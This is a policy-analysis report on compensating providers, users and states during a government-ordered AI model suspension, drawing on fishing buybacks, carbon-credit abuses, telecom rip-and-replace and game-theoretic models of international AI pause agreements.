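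The gains were uneven, and boats in ports that lost less than 10 per cent of their capacity ended up about $10,000 worse off on average, since they paid the fee and got little for it. Revenue was already falling faster in the ports that lost the most boats, which is a weakness in Strabo and her colleagues' method, but correcting for that made the estimated gains larger. However, the economists found no clear gain when they included trawlers that fished only in some years.

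It is less clear whether the fishers' profits covered the loan. Holland, Steiner and Warlick, in *Can vessel buybacks pay off* (2017), calculated that the remaining fleet earned $5.25 million a year from the retired boats' quota between 2011 and 2014 after variable costs such as fuel and wages, but only $2.37 million after fixed costs as well. Paying off the groundfish part of the loan by 2033 required $2.88 million a year. They argued that the true gain lay between the two profit figures and had probably exceeded the cost. Capacity kept falling after the quotas began. Outside the whiting fishery, the number of active boats dropped from 119 in 2009 to 83 in 2014.

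Other programmes with lasting results had similar rules. Three industry-funded buybacks in Alaska were followed by quotas or fishing cooperatives. The Australian South East Trawl Fishery already had quotas, and its efficiency gains persisted after the 1997 buyback despite reinvestment. After introducing transferable quotas for most of its fleet, Denmark cut the fleet's tonnage by 27 per cent between 2003 and 2009, mostly without aid for scrapping boats. An owner with a fixed share of the catch gains little from fitting a bigger engine. The most useful lesson for AI is to limit what owners can do with their capacity as well as how much they own.

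### Paying boats to stay in port

Tie-up payments are a closer parallel to a suspension than buybacks, which remove boats for good. A tie-up payment compensates an owner for keeping a boat in port for a fixed time. The boat, crew and licence remain, and everyone expects them to go back to work.

A government can easily pay for a tie-up that doesn't reduce fishing. A boat that fishes 200 days a year already spends 165 days in port. If the government pays the owner for 60 days of tie-up and leaves the dates open, the owner can choose days when the boat would have been in port anyway. Even if the dates are fixed, the owner can move repairs into the paid period and fish on the days originally set aside for them. When the boat returns, it can also catch the fish it left in the sea during the tie-up.

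The EU let member states meet part of their fleet-reduction targets by limiting days at sea instead of scrapping boats. The Commission concluded that these limits had weakened its last multi-year programme because they were hard to control. Paying before the promised cut has also worked poorly. When fuel prices rose in 2008, the EU temporarily relaxed its aid rules to help states restructure their fleets, and the auditors found that some states had not obtained the capacity cuts the rules required.

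An AI provider could use a paid suspension in the same way, for example by scheduling a data-centre upgrade during it. Customers can also shift their work to before or after the suspension. Suppose they normally buy 10 units of work a day from a model that goes offline for 60 days. If they buy 90 extra units in the month before the suspension and 110 extra in the month after, the provider loses 400 units of sales rather than 600, and payment for 600 would be 50% too much. An auditor should therefore check sales for at least a month on either side of the suspension, looking especially for a jump just before it, and subtract any downtime that the provider had already planned.

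### Factories that made waste gas for the money

The most expensive example of paying to stop an activity comes from climate policy. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism let projects in developing countries earn credits for cutting emissions and sell them to polluters in rich countries. Some of the projects were at factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Making it also produces HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. A factory earned 11,700 credits for each tonne of HFC-23 it destroyed.

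Destroying the gas was cheap. According to Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, the equipment cost about $13.6 million to install and $35,000 a year to run. A factory that made 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year, and produced waste gas equal to 3 per cent of that, could destroy 300 tonnes of the gas and earn 3.51 million credits a year. At an assumed price of $10 a credit, those credits would be worth $35 million. The German research institute Öko-Institut warned in 2005 that the credits could be worth more than the refrigerant cost to make, and that companies might build factories just to earn them.

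The regulators did guard against new factories by admitting only those that had operated for at least three years of a reference period ending in 2004. They limited each factory's credits using its highest output in that period and its lowest ratio of waste gas to refrigerant, or 3 per cent if that was lower. But they had announced the programme in 2003, so managers had a year or more to raise output and thereby their limit, and Munnings and colleagues cite evidence that some did. The Pacific groundfish auction avoided this problem by using revenue from years that had ended well before anyone could bid.

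Some factories also treated the limit as a target. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in EIA (2010) that several factories' refrigerant output matched the amount eligible for credits each year. Two factories produced waste gas at a higher rate when it earned credits than when it did not. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found a similar pattern, including factories that cut or stopped production when they could earn no more credits.

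Russian factories earned credits under a separate Kyoto scheme. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that waste gas at two of them rose dramatically between 2008, when the credits began, and 2013, as Scientific American reported in *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) pointed out that output of the factories' main product had not risen to match. An auditor could have caught this by dividing the amount of waste gas by the amount of main product.

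Munnings and colleagues offer a partial defence of the Clean Development Mechanism. They studied twelve factories, eleven in China and one in Mexico, and estimated what each would have emitted without the credits. The credit limits stayed fixed while the refrigerant business grew, so factories also destroyed some HFC-23 without earning credits for it. These uncredited cuts nearly equalled the undeserved credits. The conclusion depends on estimates of emissions that nobody can observe, and it concerns only the climate. The buyers still paid far more than the cuts cost. The scheme issued 540 million credits for HFC-23 projects, and the EU barred its companies from using them after April 2013.

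Better estimates may not be enough. Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, modeled the problem as a two-move game. A factory owner decides whether to produce the gas, and then the scheme's board decides whether to grant credits for destroying it. If the board refuses, the gas goes into the air, and if it grants the credits, the owner destroys the gas. The board prefers to grant them even if it knows the factory would not exist without them. The owner foresees this and builds. Calel showed that repeating the game does not help, because the owner always does best by building. He recommended either giving the board a way to make its refusals believable or paying for the equipment directly through an international fund.

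### Launching a model to be paid for stopping it

The same game could arise with AI. Suppose a provider in state A can launch a risky model that will earn $50 million outside a planned suspension, or put the same staff on a safer project that will earn $80 million. With no payment, it chooses the safer project. If A pays $60 million to suspend each risky model, the launch is worth $110 million and the provider goes ahead. Even if A announces that it won't pay for new models, it will pay if leaving this one on would do $200 million of damage and A has no other way to stop it.

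The natural rule is to set the eligibility date in the past, so that A pays only for business that existed before anyone proposed the scheme. The rule is credible only if A also has the legal power to switch off newer models without paying. Otherwise a provider can keep its newer model running until A gives in and pays.

AI models are also replaced much more often than boats. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the June order came, and a date two years in the past would exclude most of the models that customers use. So the date should fix the amount of business that qualifies without specifying the models. When a provider replaces a model, the new one would take over the old one's entitlement. EU fishing rules similarly require an owner who brings a new boat into the fleet to withdraw one of the same tonnage and power.

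An auditor can look for a cluster of launches after talk of payment began. Other suspicious signs are very low prices, customers with links to the provider, and usage that climbs to exactly the amount that qualifies for payment and then stops, as refrigerant output did.

### Suspending a model that customers are leaving

A provider may also offer to suspend a model it was about to retire, which would put it in the same position as the Spanish owner whose boat had burned. A test based on the past year's use would not catch this, because a model can be heavily used for ten months and hardly used by the eleventh.

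The scheme can pay a provider for the computing power it used to serve its strongest models on the eligibility date or in the weeks before the suspension, whichever is lower. Suppose a provider used 20,000 chips on the eligibility date. If it uses 50,000 just before the suspension, perhaps because it expects to be paid, it is paid for 20,000. If customers have left and it uses only 5,000, it is paid for 5,000. This rule underpays a provider that has grown honestly, and AI companies have grown very quickly. The government could raise the older figure by the average growth of the whole industry, which no small provider can affect much. That would not work in a country where one company has most of the market.

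When a real suspension starts, sales, traffic and electricity use should all fall sharply that day. If they barely move, or had already been falling for weeks, the suspension is nominal and the government is paying to stop something that had already ended.

### Moving the chips

Computing power is the easiest capacity to bring back, because a provider can reassign a chip within hours. Suppose A's strongest models in the invented case run on 400,000 chips. During the 60 days, older models run on 160,000 of these to serve the customers who switch. The other 240,000 should stand idle or be used for safety research.

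If providers instead use 80,000 of the freed chips to train new models, a third of the capacity that A is paying to keep idle is still working on something that may be more dangerous. A could take readings from the data centres and reduce the payment in proportion, which would cut the providers' $1.8 billion to $1.2 billion. The $600 million deduction comes to $125 per chip per day. A provider that is racing a competitor may think a day of training is worth more than that, so A also needs a ban on using the freed chips to train stronger models, with a penalty for breaking it. Electricity use is a good check because idle chips use much less power than busy ones. If a data centre reports 80,000 idle chips but its electricity bill hasn't changed, its operator needs to explain why.

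The older models can become stronger, like the boats with new engines. A provider can give an older model more computing power per request, or connect it to better tools, until it does much of what the suspended model did. Some improvement is welcome because it reduces users' losses. But if the aim is to remove a dangerous ability, the agreement should freeze the older models at the versions that were on sale and limit their computing power per request. An auditor could divide the number of chips serving the older models by the number of requests. If that ratio rises steadily during the suspension, the provider is probably upgrading the models.

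A provider can also move its service abroad without moving any chips, by copying the model to rented computers there and serving the same customers. This is easier than selling a boat to a foreign owner. The Pacific boats were banned from every fishery, and a condition on payment should likewise apply to the model and its owner wherever the computers are. Signs of a breach would include an affiliate signing a large contract to rent computers abroad shortly before the suspension, or a sudden rise in foreign traffic from A's customers.

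These rules do not apply to a company that takes no money. If a provider in a fourth country expands to serve the customers A and B have turned away, A and B have no payment to withhold from it, and the only remedy is to bring its government into the agreement.

Paying for the wrong unit would make every one of these problems worse. The EU measured boats by tonnage and engine power, which were easy to record but poor measures of how many fish a boat could catch. Counting the chips a provider owns would be a similar mistake. A provider that expected a payment for each idle chip would have a reason to buy chips and leave them idle, just as a fisher who expects a buyback has a reason to build a boat. If payment covers only chips that were serving customers on the eligibility date, the provider gains nothing by buying more.

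## Paying the people and businesses that depend on the service

A and B have only a few providers between them, but those providers have millions of customers. Most of these customers couldn't prove their losses, and their only legal relationship is with the provider, which is a foreign company for anyone in C. In June 2026, that relationship got them a partial refund at best.

### Refunds in June 2026

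Most of what is known about the refunds comes from press reports and customers' accounts. Customers who upgraded their plans between 9 and 14 June could reportedly get a prorated refund if they cancelled by 20 June, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *After Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's standard terms described payments as non-refundable unless the terms expressly provided otherwise, so Tech Jack Solutions advised customers to get confirmation before cancelling.

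TechTimes' *US Government Pulls Anthropic's Fable 5 Offline* (2026) describes customers' complaints about refunds. Some people who had bought the top plan to use Fable 5 were offered only part of the price difference and could not return to their old plan. Others were told they were ineligible for a refund because they had cancelled too quickly. People who had subscribed through Apple's App Store had to ask Apple for a refund. Many said they would rather have the model back than the money.

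Prorating alone can explain a partial refund. Suppose a customer moved from a $20 plan to a $100 plan on 10 June and cancelled on 20 June. Prorating the $80 difference over the 20 days left in her billing month gives a refund of about $53. Prorating from 12 June, when Fable 5 went offline, gives about $75. A compensation scheme should use the earlier date, because she did not choose to lose the model.

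Customers in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom may also get a prorated refund within 14 days of purchase, for any reason, according to Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan*.

Subscribers who stayed got more free access later. Anthropic originally included Fable 5 in their plans until 22 June. When the model returned on 1 July, Anthropic included it for up to half of each subscriber's weekly allowance, but only until 7 July. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* pointed out that this offer was shorter than the original. Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026) reported that the company extended it to 12 July after a backlash, and the company later extended it again to 19 July. By then subscribers had had about 22 days, compared with the 14 first promised.

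Anthropic then gave customers on its cheaper paid plans $100 of credit (*Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*, 2026). The company tied the credit to the end of free access, though it resembles compensation. Anyone with a qualifying plan on 19 July could claim it, even someone who had joined the day before, but a customer who had left in June got nothing. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison argued that Anthropic kept Fable 5 in its more expensive plans because rivals, above all OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had made it untenable to sell a $100 or $200 subscription without the company's best model.

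### What a business contract covers

Businesses that used Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface paid by use, so their bills for it stopped when the model was suspended. Their losses came from disruption to the work they had built on it, which contracts rarely cover. Cloud software contracts usually let the supplier suspend the service when the law requires it, and they tend to exclude lost profits and cap damages, often at about a year's fees.

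Without such clauses, American contract law would still generally excuse a supplier that cannot perform because it must obey a government order, unless the supplier was at fault for the order. The supplier would normally have to refund customers for service it did not deliver, but it would not owe them for the resulting harm. An American customer might object that the June order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic could not be sure of complying without disabling the models for everyone, according to *Who pulls the plug* (2026), a note the law firm Mishcon de Reya published two days after the order.

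Large customers can negotiate better terms, such as guaranteed access to an older model or help with switching, but small firms usually accept the standard ones. Most business users can therefore expect only a refund from the provider and, judging by the *Omnia* decision, probably nothing from an American court. Any further compensation has to come from a government scheme.

### Rip and replace

The United States has run such a scheme for small telecoms carriers, many of which had lawfully built their networks with equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. In 2020 it designated both companies as threats to national security. A law signed that March required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to reimburse carriers for removing the equipment. The programme became known as "rip and replace". The carriers resemble dependent users of an AI model because they had arranged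 their businesses around a product that the government then decided was dangerous.

A company qualified if it provided service to American customers and had obtained the equipment by 30 June 2020. Carriers with two million or fewer customers had priority. The programme covers the reasonable cost of removing, replacing and disposing of equipment, but not lost income. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), reviewers consider whether carriers typically incur the cost when they switch, how it compares with the alternatives, and what the new equipment can do that the old could not. They also compare claims with a catalogue of price ranges. These checks make it harder for a carrier to get a better network at public expense.

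Congress appropriated $1.9 billion before it knew how much carriers would ask for. The FCC approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, so in 2022 it allocated each smaller carrier 39.5 per cent of its approved costs and turned down Level 3, a larger company, for lack of money.

A carrier reimbursed for 39.5 per cent of its replacement costs still had to find the rest to have a working network. By January 2024 only five participants had finished the programme, which was meant to make service safer. TechYes reported that the FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, told Congress that almost 40 per cent of the carriers could not afford to replace their equipment without more money and that several might have to shut down. Some areas could have lost service altogether.

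In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury. In April 2025 the smaller carriers' allocations rose to 100 per cent of their costs, and Level 3 got what was left, which covered 29.79 per cent of its costs. The FCC gave the smaller carriers until 8 May 2026 to finish, and costs incurred after a carrier's deadline are not eligible for reimbursement, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026).

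Full funding helped carriers finish more projects. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) reported that the number completed rose from 13 in December 2025 to 53 in June 2026, out of 126. But most of the remaining carriers needed more time. About 35 per cent of those that filed status updates had trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17 per cent six months earlier, and some blamed competition from other buyers. Others were short of workers or were waiting for permits. By the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved payments of $1.49 billion, about 30 per cent of the costs it had accepted in 2022. It repaid the Treasury loan in September, helped by an auction of radio spectrum, according to FCC (2026).

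The programme required a lot of paperwork. The FCC had received 57,743 claims by the end of May, more than 400 for each project. It handled them well, taking about two weeks on average in early 2026, and it classed less than 0.1 per cent of payments as improper. Checking invoices is feasible for a hundred or so carriers, but it would not work for millions of AI subscribers with small losses.

Two carriers sued for money they believed the government had promised them. PTA-FLA, which had once served about 4,000 customers, asked for $274 million to rebuild its network, or roughly $68,000 for each former customer. The FCC had rejected its application because the company stopped operating in 2014. PTA-FLA said its network was only temporarily offline and it had removed its equipment early because officials assured carriers they would not lose out. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims dismissed the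 case in *Pta-Fla, Inc. v. United States* (2026), mainly because federal law sends such disputes to an appeals court, and only after the full Commission has ruled. PTA-FLA had been waiting for that ruling since February 2024. The same court dismissed SI Wireless's $157 million claim on similar grounds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Equipment Removal Lawsuit Gets Tossed by Claims Court* (2026).

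The FCC had good reason to refuse payment for a network that had not operated for years. But a business that switches before the rules are final should know whether its costs will be eligible for compensation, or others will wait for the money before they switch. A scheme for AI users also needs an appeal body with a deadline, since a small firm is unlikely to survive a wait of more than two years.

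### Britain's operators paid for themselves

Britain ordered operators to remove the same equipment but did not reimburse them. In July 2020 the government banned them from buying new Huawei equipment for 5G networks after the end of that year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. BT, the largest operator, estimated its cost at about £500 million.

British ministers expected the decision to delay 5G by two to three years, so customers bore some of the burden by waiting. But unlike the United States, Britain did not promise carriers money that it had not set aside.

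The approach worked in Britain because BT and its main competitors were large companies that could spread the expense over seven years of ordinary upgrades. Rural American carriers had less money and a one-year deadline that began when the FCC first paid them. An AI suspension with a day's warning would put even a large company closer to the rural carriers' position, though it could probably still borrow to get through 60 days.

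### Money or help in kind

Cash helps users only if someone is selling what they need, and in a suspension they all look for it in the same week. If C's hospitals want 3,000 temporary records clerks and the country has 2,000, extra money raises the clerks' wages and leaves 1,000 posts empty. The carriers had the same problem over a longer period when they struggled to get equipment after they were fully funded. A government can add to the supply by arranging help in kind beforehand, for example by training civil servants to step in.

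The cheapest help is usually access to an older model. In the invented case, A's providers already plan to serve customers on older models, using 160,000 chips. Those models would be busiest on the day the strong ones go offline, so a government could require providers to serve hospitals and emergency services first. This would cost almost nothing, but it would only work for a hospital that had tested its software on the older model, because instructions written for one model can fail on another.

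The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House bill on emergency shutdowns, lists moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier model alongside milder measures, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its capabilities. But the bill does not name this move among the actions that an emergency order may require. That list is not exhaustive, so an order could probably require the move anyway, though a hospital that relies on the model could not count on it.

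Some users need skilled people more than software. A benefits office that has used a model to sort applications for two years may have nobody left who knows how to do it by hand. Lending the office experienced staff for 60 days would keep benefit payments going, whereas a compensation cheque would arrive after claimants had missed their rent.

Time to migrate can be worth more than either. The hypothetical law firm described earlier lost $210,000 in a 60-day suspension, including $100,000 of work during the ten days it took to move to an older model. With ten days' notice, it could move while the strong model was still running. It would then lose $120,000, made up of $60,000 for the move and $1,000 a day for 60 days. The notice would save the firm $90,000 and cost the government no money.

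The notice would prolong the danger that prompted the suspension by ten days. A government could give notice only to critical services, under close monitoring, and cut off everyone else immediately. The US government restored access in a similarly staged way in June, when it let selected organisations have Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5.

Cash is still better for ordinary businesses, whose needs vary too much for officials to guess. An accountancy firm may want to hire temporary staff, while a design studio may prefer to postpone its work and use the money for rent. An official fallback service could also give one provider thousands of new customers, some of whom would stay after the suspension ended.

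### Dividing a limited budget

Suppose C sets aside $400 million for its users, who lose $1 billion. If it pays everyone the same proportion of their losses, each gets 40 per cent, almost exactly the share the American carriers got in 2022. A hospital that needs $1 million to keep its records running would have to find the other $600,000 or do without. C could instead pay for critical services first, then small organisations' switching costs, and spend whatever is left on flat refunds. The breakdown below is hypothetical, like the rest of the case.

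| Millions of dollars | Loss | Equal shares | Priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical services | 200 | 80 | 200 |
| Small organisations | 300 | 120 | 140 |
| Large firms | 250 | 100 | 0 |
| Individual subscribers | 250 | 100 | 60 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **400** | **400** |

Critical services come first because their failure harms people who never chose to rely on an AI model, such as patients. Where possible, the money should pay for goods and services that help them, rather than go out as cash. C would have to publish the list of critical services before any alarm, or trade associations would apply to be on it on the day of the alarm.

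Small organisations come next because a few bad weeks can close them, while large firms can borrow. They would share $140 million for switching costs but get nothing for lost profits, which are harder to prove. A sharp size limit would be unfair to firms just above it, so the payment should shrink gradually as firms get larger.

The remaining $60 million would give each of the 6 million subscribers $10. That is a small amount, but subscribers still have the older models. C could use the providers' billing records to send it automatically. Large firms would get whatever refund their contracts allow. If A's and B's providers returned part of the subscription fees themselves, C could spend its $60 million on the small organisations' other losses.

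Kaplow's objection to compensation applies here too, because full reimbursement favors those who prepared least. Suppose one clinic spends $20,000 on a backup system and loses $5,000 in the suspension, while another spends nothing and loses $60,000. If C reimburses both losses in full, the first clinic is still out $20,000 and the second is out nothing, so few clinics would prepare for the next suspension.

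C can fix much of this by paying all organisations of the same type a standard amount, whatever their actual losses. If both clinics receive $25,000, the careful one breaks even and the careless one is $35,000 short. The amount should reflect what switching costs a clinic that took reasonable precautions. After June 2026 it is also harder for an organisation to claim that it had no warning. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* told law firms to avoid letting anything critical depend on a single tool or model.

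A standard amount works less well for a hospital. If it has no fallback and the standard payment will not keep it open, C will pay the rest, and the hospital's managers know that. Calel found the same problem with payments for destroying waste gas, where refusing to pay did more harm than paying. C could recover some of the money afterwards, but it would come out of the hospital's budget for treating patients. C would do better to make a tested fallback a condition of running a critical service and to inspect the fallback every year, as it might already do with a backup generator. The inspection should include a day when the hospital runs without its main model.

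## Calculating payments between states

When C compensates its hospitals and small firms, the money stays in C. This shifts part of the $1 billion loss from users to taxpayers, but C as a whole is still $1 billion worse off. A side payment crosses a border, and B and C might offer one to A because the suspension requires A's agreement.

Payments can make a mutual suspension acceptable only if its total benefit to the states exceeds its total cost to them. Each state must also end up better off than it would be with no deal, and no state may do better by staying out while the others go ahead.

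A state that values the reduced risk at *b*, loses *c* and receives a net payment of *t* gains *b* − *c* + *t*. Every dollar that A receives comes from B or C, so the payments add up to zero across the three states, and their gains add up to the surplus, which is the total of *b* − *c*. All three states can therefore gain only if the surplus is positive. If it is negative, at least one state loses, whatever payments they negotiate.

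### A bargain among A, B and C

In the earlier calculations, all three states valued the added safety equally. Suppose instead that A and B each value it at $5 billion and C, a smaller country, at $2 billion. Their losses are still $6 billion for A, $2 billion for B and $1 billion for C.

| Billions of dollars | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the reduced risk | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
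| Loss from the suspension | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Gain without payments | −1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Payment received (+) or made (−) | +2.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| **Gain with payments** | **1.0** | **1.5** | **0.5** | **3.0** |

Without payments, A would lose $1 billion from the suspension, so it refuses, and B and C lose the $4 billion that the suspension was worth to them. If B pays A $1.5 billion and C pays A $0.5 billion, all three gain.

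Other prices would also work. A needs at least $1 billion, and B and C can together afford up to $4 billion. An equal split of the surplus would give each state $1 billion, with B paying $2 billion and C paying nothing. In *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities* (1997), a paper about pollution that crosses borders, Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens proposed that countries share the total cost in proportion to how much each benefits. Under this rule, A would bear five-twelfths of the $9 billion, or $3.75 billion, and receive $2.25 billion to cover the rest of its costs. B would pay $1.75 billion and C $0.5 billion.

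A values its own safety at $5 billion, but B can't check that figure and A has a reason to understate it. A may also pass on its providers' exaggerations. If A accepted their claim of $3.36 billion instead of the true $1.8 billion, its loss would appear to be $7.56 billion, and it would ask for at least $2.56 billion. B could pay that alone and still gain $0.44 billion. But if A also understated its benefit by $1.5 billion, it would demand $4.06 billion, slightly more than B and C can afford, and a worthwhile deal would collapse.

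### Why C might not pay

C's users depend on A's and B's models, so if A and B suspend them, C loses the service whether or not it signs. C gets $2 billion in safety benefits and loses $1 billion from the lost service, for a net gain of $1 billion. Paying its share would reduce that gain to $0.5 billion, so C does better as a free rider.

If C free rides, A and B can still agree on the suspension, because any payment from B to A between $1 billion and $3 billion leaves both better off. If B pays the full $2 billion, A and B each gain $1 billion. C's free riding costs B $0.5 billion.

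If B valued the reduced risk at only $2.5 billion, it could pay at most $0.5 billion, half of what A needs. C would have to pay the rest or lose the suspension. B might try to put C in this position deliberately by having its parliament approve only $0.5 billion. But C knows that B gains $3 billion before payments, and would probably guess that the parliament will vote for more.

Chander and Tulkens avoid the problem by assuming that when one country leaves, the others stop cooperating and each acts for itself. C's refusal would then end the suspension and leave C with nothing, so C pays. This assumption is hard to believe in the invented case, because A and B together gain $2 billion by continuing without C.

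A milder threat may be more credible. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2015) models countries that pollute and invest in green technology. In the model, only large groups commit for a long time, so a country that stays out may be left with a short agreement. Suppose A and B would suspend for only 30 days without C, halving every benefit and loss. C would then gain $0.5 billion by staying out, the same as it gains by paying for the full 60 days.

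Free riding is a greater risk when several states could each afford the whole payment. Suppose B is two equal states, each gaining $1.5 billion from the suspension, and A needs $1 billion. Each state gains a net $0.5 billion if it pays alone and $1.5 billion if the other pays. If they can't coordinate, each pays with a probability of one third in the symmetric equilibrium, which makes paying and waiting equally attractive. There is then a four in nine chance that neither pays and the deal fails. They could avoid this by each promising $0.5 billion on condition that the other does the same.

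Binding promises of payment do not always produce the best joint outcome. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2005), the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie studied games in which players can promise one another payments that depend on what everybody later does. They found that the result can be inefficient even when everyone has full information and contracts cost nothing. Each player chooses its promises to improve its own position, and those promises may not support the outcome with the largest surplus.

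### Why differences between states help

Scott Barrett's *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001) found that payments can bring more countries into an agreement when the countries differ strongly, but not when they are alike. This is surprising, since similar countries should find it easier to agree.

Suppose ten identical states could each switch off their models at a cost of $2.5 billion, and each switch-off is worth $1 billion to every state. Three states that act together each gain $0.5 billion. None of them leaves, because the other two would then lose money and stop. Suppose the three then pay a fourth state $1.5 billion to join, which is just enough to keep its total gain at the $3 billion it had as a free rider. Each of the three gains $1 billion after paying its $0.5 billion share, so everyone appears satisfied. But the agreement now has one more member than it needs, so if one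 of the payers leaves, the other three will carry on, and the leaver will gain $3 billion without paying or switching off its models.

In a more unequal example, three of the ten states value every switch-off at $3 billion and the other seven value it at only $0.1 billion. The three will switch off whatever the others do, since each gains more from its own switch-off than it spends. The seven will do nothing unless they are each paid $2.4 billion. Any one of the three would gain by making these payments alone, so the deal does not depend on all three staying in.

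*Can international environmental cooperation be bought?* (Fuentes-Albero and Rubio, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion for countries that differ in the cost of cutting pollution or in the damage they suffer from it. These differences alone had little effect on the size of an agreement, but they allowed more cooperation when members could pay one another. For AI, this suggests that a rich state will find it easier to buy cooperation from a small provider state than from a rival with similar stakes.

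Payments can also discourage countries from doing what they would have done without them. In Hoel and Schneider (1997), *Incentives to participate in an international environmental agreement*, the members of an agreement pay outsiders to reduce their emissions. Once membership is fixed, this can make everybody better off. But a country that expects payment as an outsider has less reason to join, and if this effect is strong enough, total emissions are higher than they would be without payments.

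B could behave like one of those countries. It gains $3 billion from the suspension without any payment, but once it sees A getting $2 billion, it may claim that it needs money too. If A and B both wait for payment, only C is left to pay, and C can spare at most $1 billion. The states could limit payments to losses that an independent assessor confirms, so B would get nothing. That limit is harder to apply to a state whose participation everybody needs. China and India, for example, held out for money before joining the ozone treaty.

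### Adding A's strategic lead

So far A's loss has included only what its providers and users lose in 60 days. Suppose a fourth state, D, stays outside the agreement, and its providers keep working while A's are idle. A's government believes that losing ground to D adds $4 billion to A's loss.

A's total loss is now $10 billion, and the three states together lose $13 billion and gain $12 billion. A needs at least $5 billion in compensation, but B and C can pay at most $4 billion without losing overall. No transfer works under any cost-sharing rule, because there is no surplus to share.

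The $4 billion is not extravagant. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If A had a seven-month lead and valued each month equally, a payment of $4 billion for losing two months would value the whole lead at $14 billion. Many governments would value such a lead much more highly, especially if they thought it could decide a war.

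### Whether the leader or the follower needs the money

Some models of AI competition imply that the other states should pay the leader, which seems natural because the leader gives up the most. Other models imply that the leader should pay. The models differ mainly in whether the agreement takes away the leader's advantage.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, assume an equal agreement between two rival powers. The guarantees are devices attached to AI chips that let one country verify how another uses the chips. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each country. Without it, they race, and the winner gets *U* and the loser gets nothing. The race also has a probability *p* of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. A country with a probability *q* of winning therefore expects *U* × *q* × (1 − *p*) from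 the race.

Aarne and Petrie's example sets *U* at 1.5 and *p* at 0.1, so a country prefers the agreement unless its chance of winning is above about 74 per cent. A leader with an 80 per cent chance stays out because it expects 1.08 from racing and only 1 from the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could then offer concessions. They don't calculate the size of the concessions, but their numbers imply a range. The leader needs at least 0.08 more to join, and the laggard could give up as much as 0.73, since it expects only 0.27 from racing.

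The two countries' expected values from racing always add up to *U* × (1 − *p*), no matter who is ahead. The agreement is worth 2 in total, so a concession can work whenever *U* × (1 − *p*) is below 2. The size of the lead affects only how large the concession must be. If each country valued victory at 3 instead of 1.5, the race would be worth 2.7 and no concession would be enough. This calculation assumes that one country can transfer value to the other without loss. It also treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.5, the race in their example would be worth 1.8, leaving much less to bargain over.

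In Gan's model, a pause preserves the leading country's advantage over the other. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country gets 3.2 if it secretly resumes work and the other doesn't respond in time. The countries pay for monitoring to deter cheating, and monitoring becomes more expensive as the pause goes on. Computing power keeps growing, so a follower that cheats could catch the paused leader in 12 months at the start but in only 5.7 months two years later.

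Gan finds that voluntary cooperation between two countries can last until month 18.9. After the cost of monitoring, the agreement is worth 1.64 to each country at the start, 1.04 at month 18 and 0.70 at month 24, while racing is worth 1.0. A side payment can't extend cooperation, because by month 24 both countries would do better by racing and neither would have any gain from the agreement to share. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and can verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 at the original monitoring cost. A state that wants a long pause may therefore get more for its money by paying for inspections than by paying its rival.

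Payments become useful in Gan's model when the two countries have unequal stakes. Suppose the leader would end a race with 55 per cent of the strategic control at issue. Before monitoring costs, the leader gains 1.56 from cooperating, but the follower gains only 1.44 and has more reason to cheat. Cooperation then lasts only until month 10.8. Gan doesn't include payments between the countries, but suppose the leader pays the follower 0.2 at the end if neither has cheated. The follower's gain rises to 1.64 and the leader's falls to 1.36. By Gan's formula, cooperation then lasts until month 18.9 again, so the leader gives up about an eighth of its gain to add eight months.

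Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also find that the country behind may be the harder one to satisfy. They model a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every economically relevant field. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If a country that races wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that humans lose control of the system, which costs both countries *C*. A country that pauses avoids this danger but is less likely to win. If the leader pauses, the laggard will also pause only if

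*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *P* − 1

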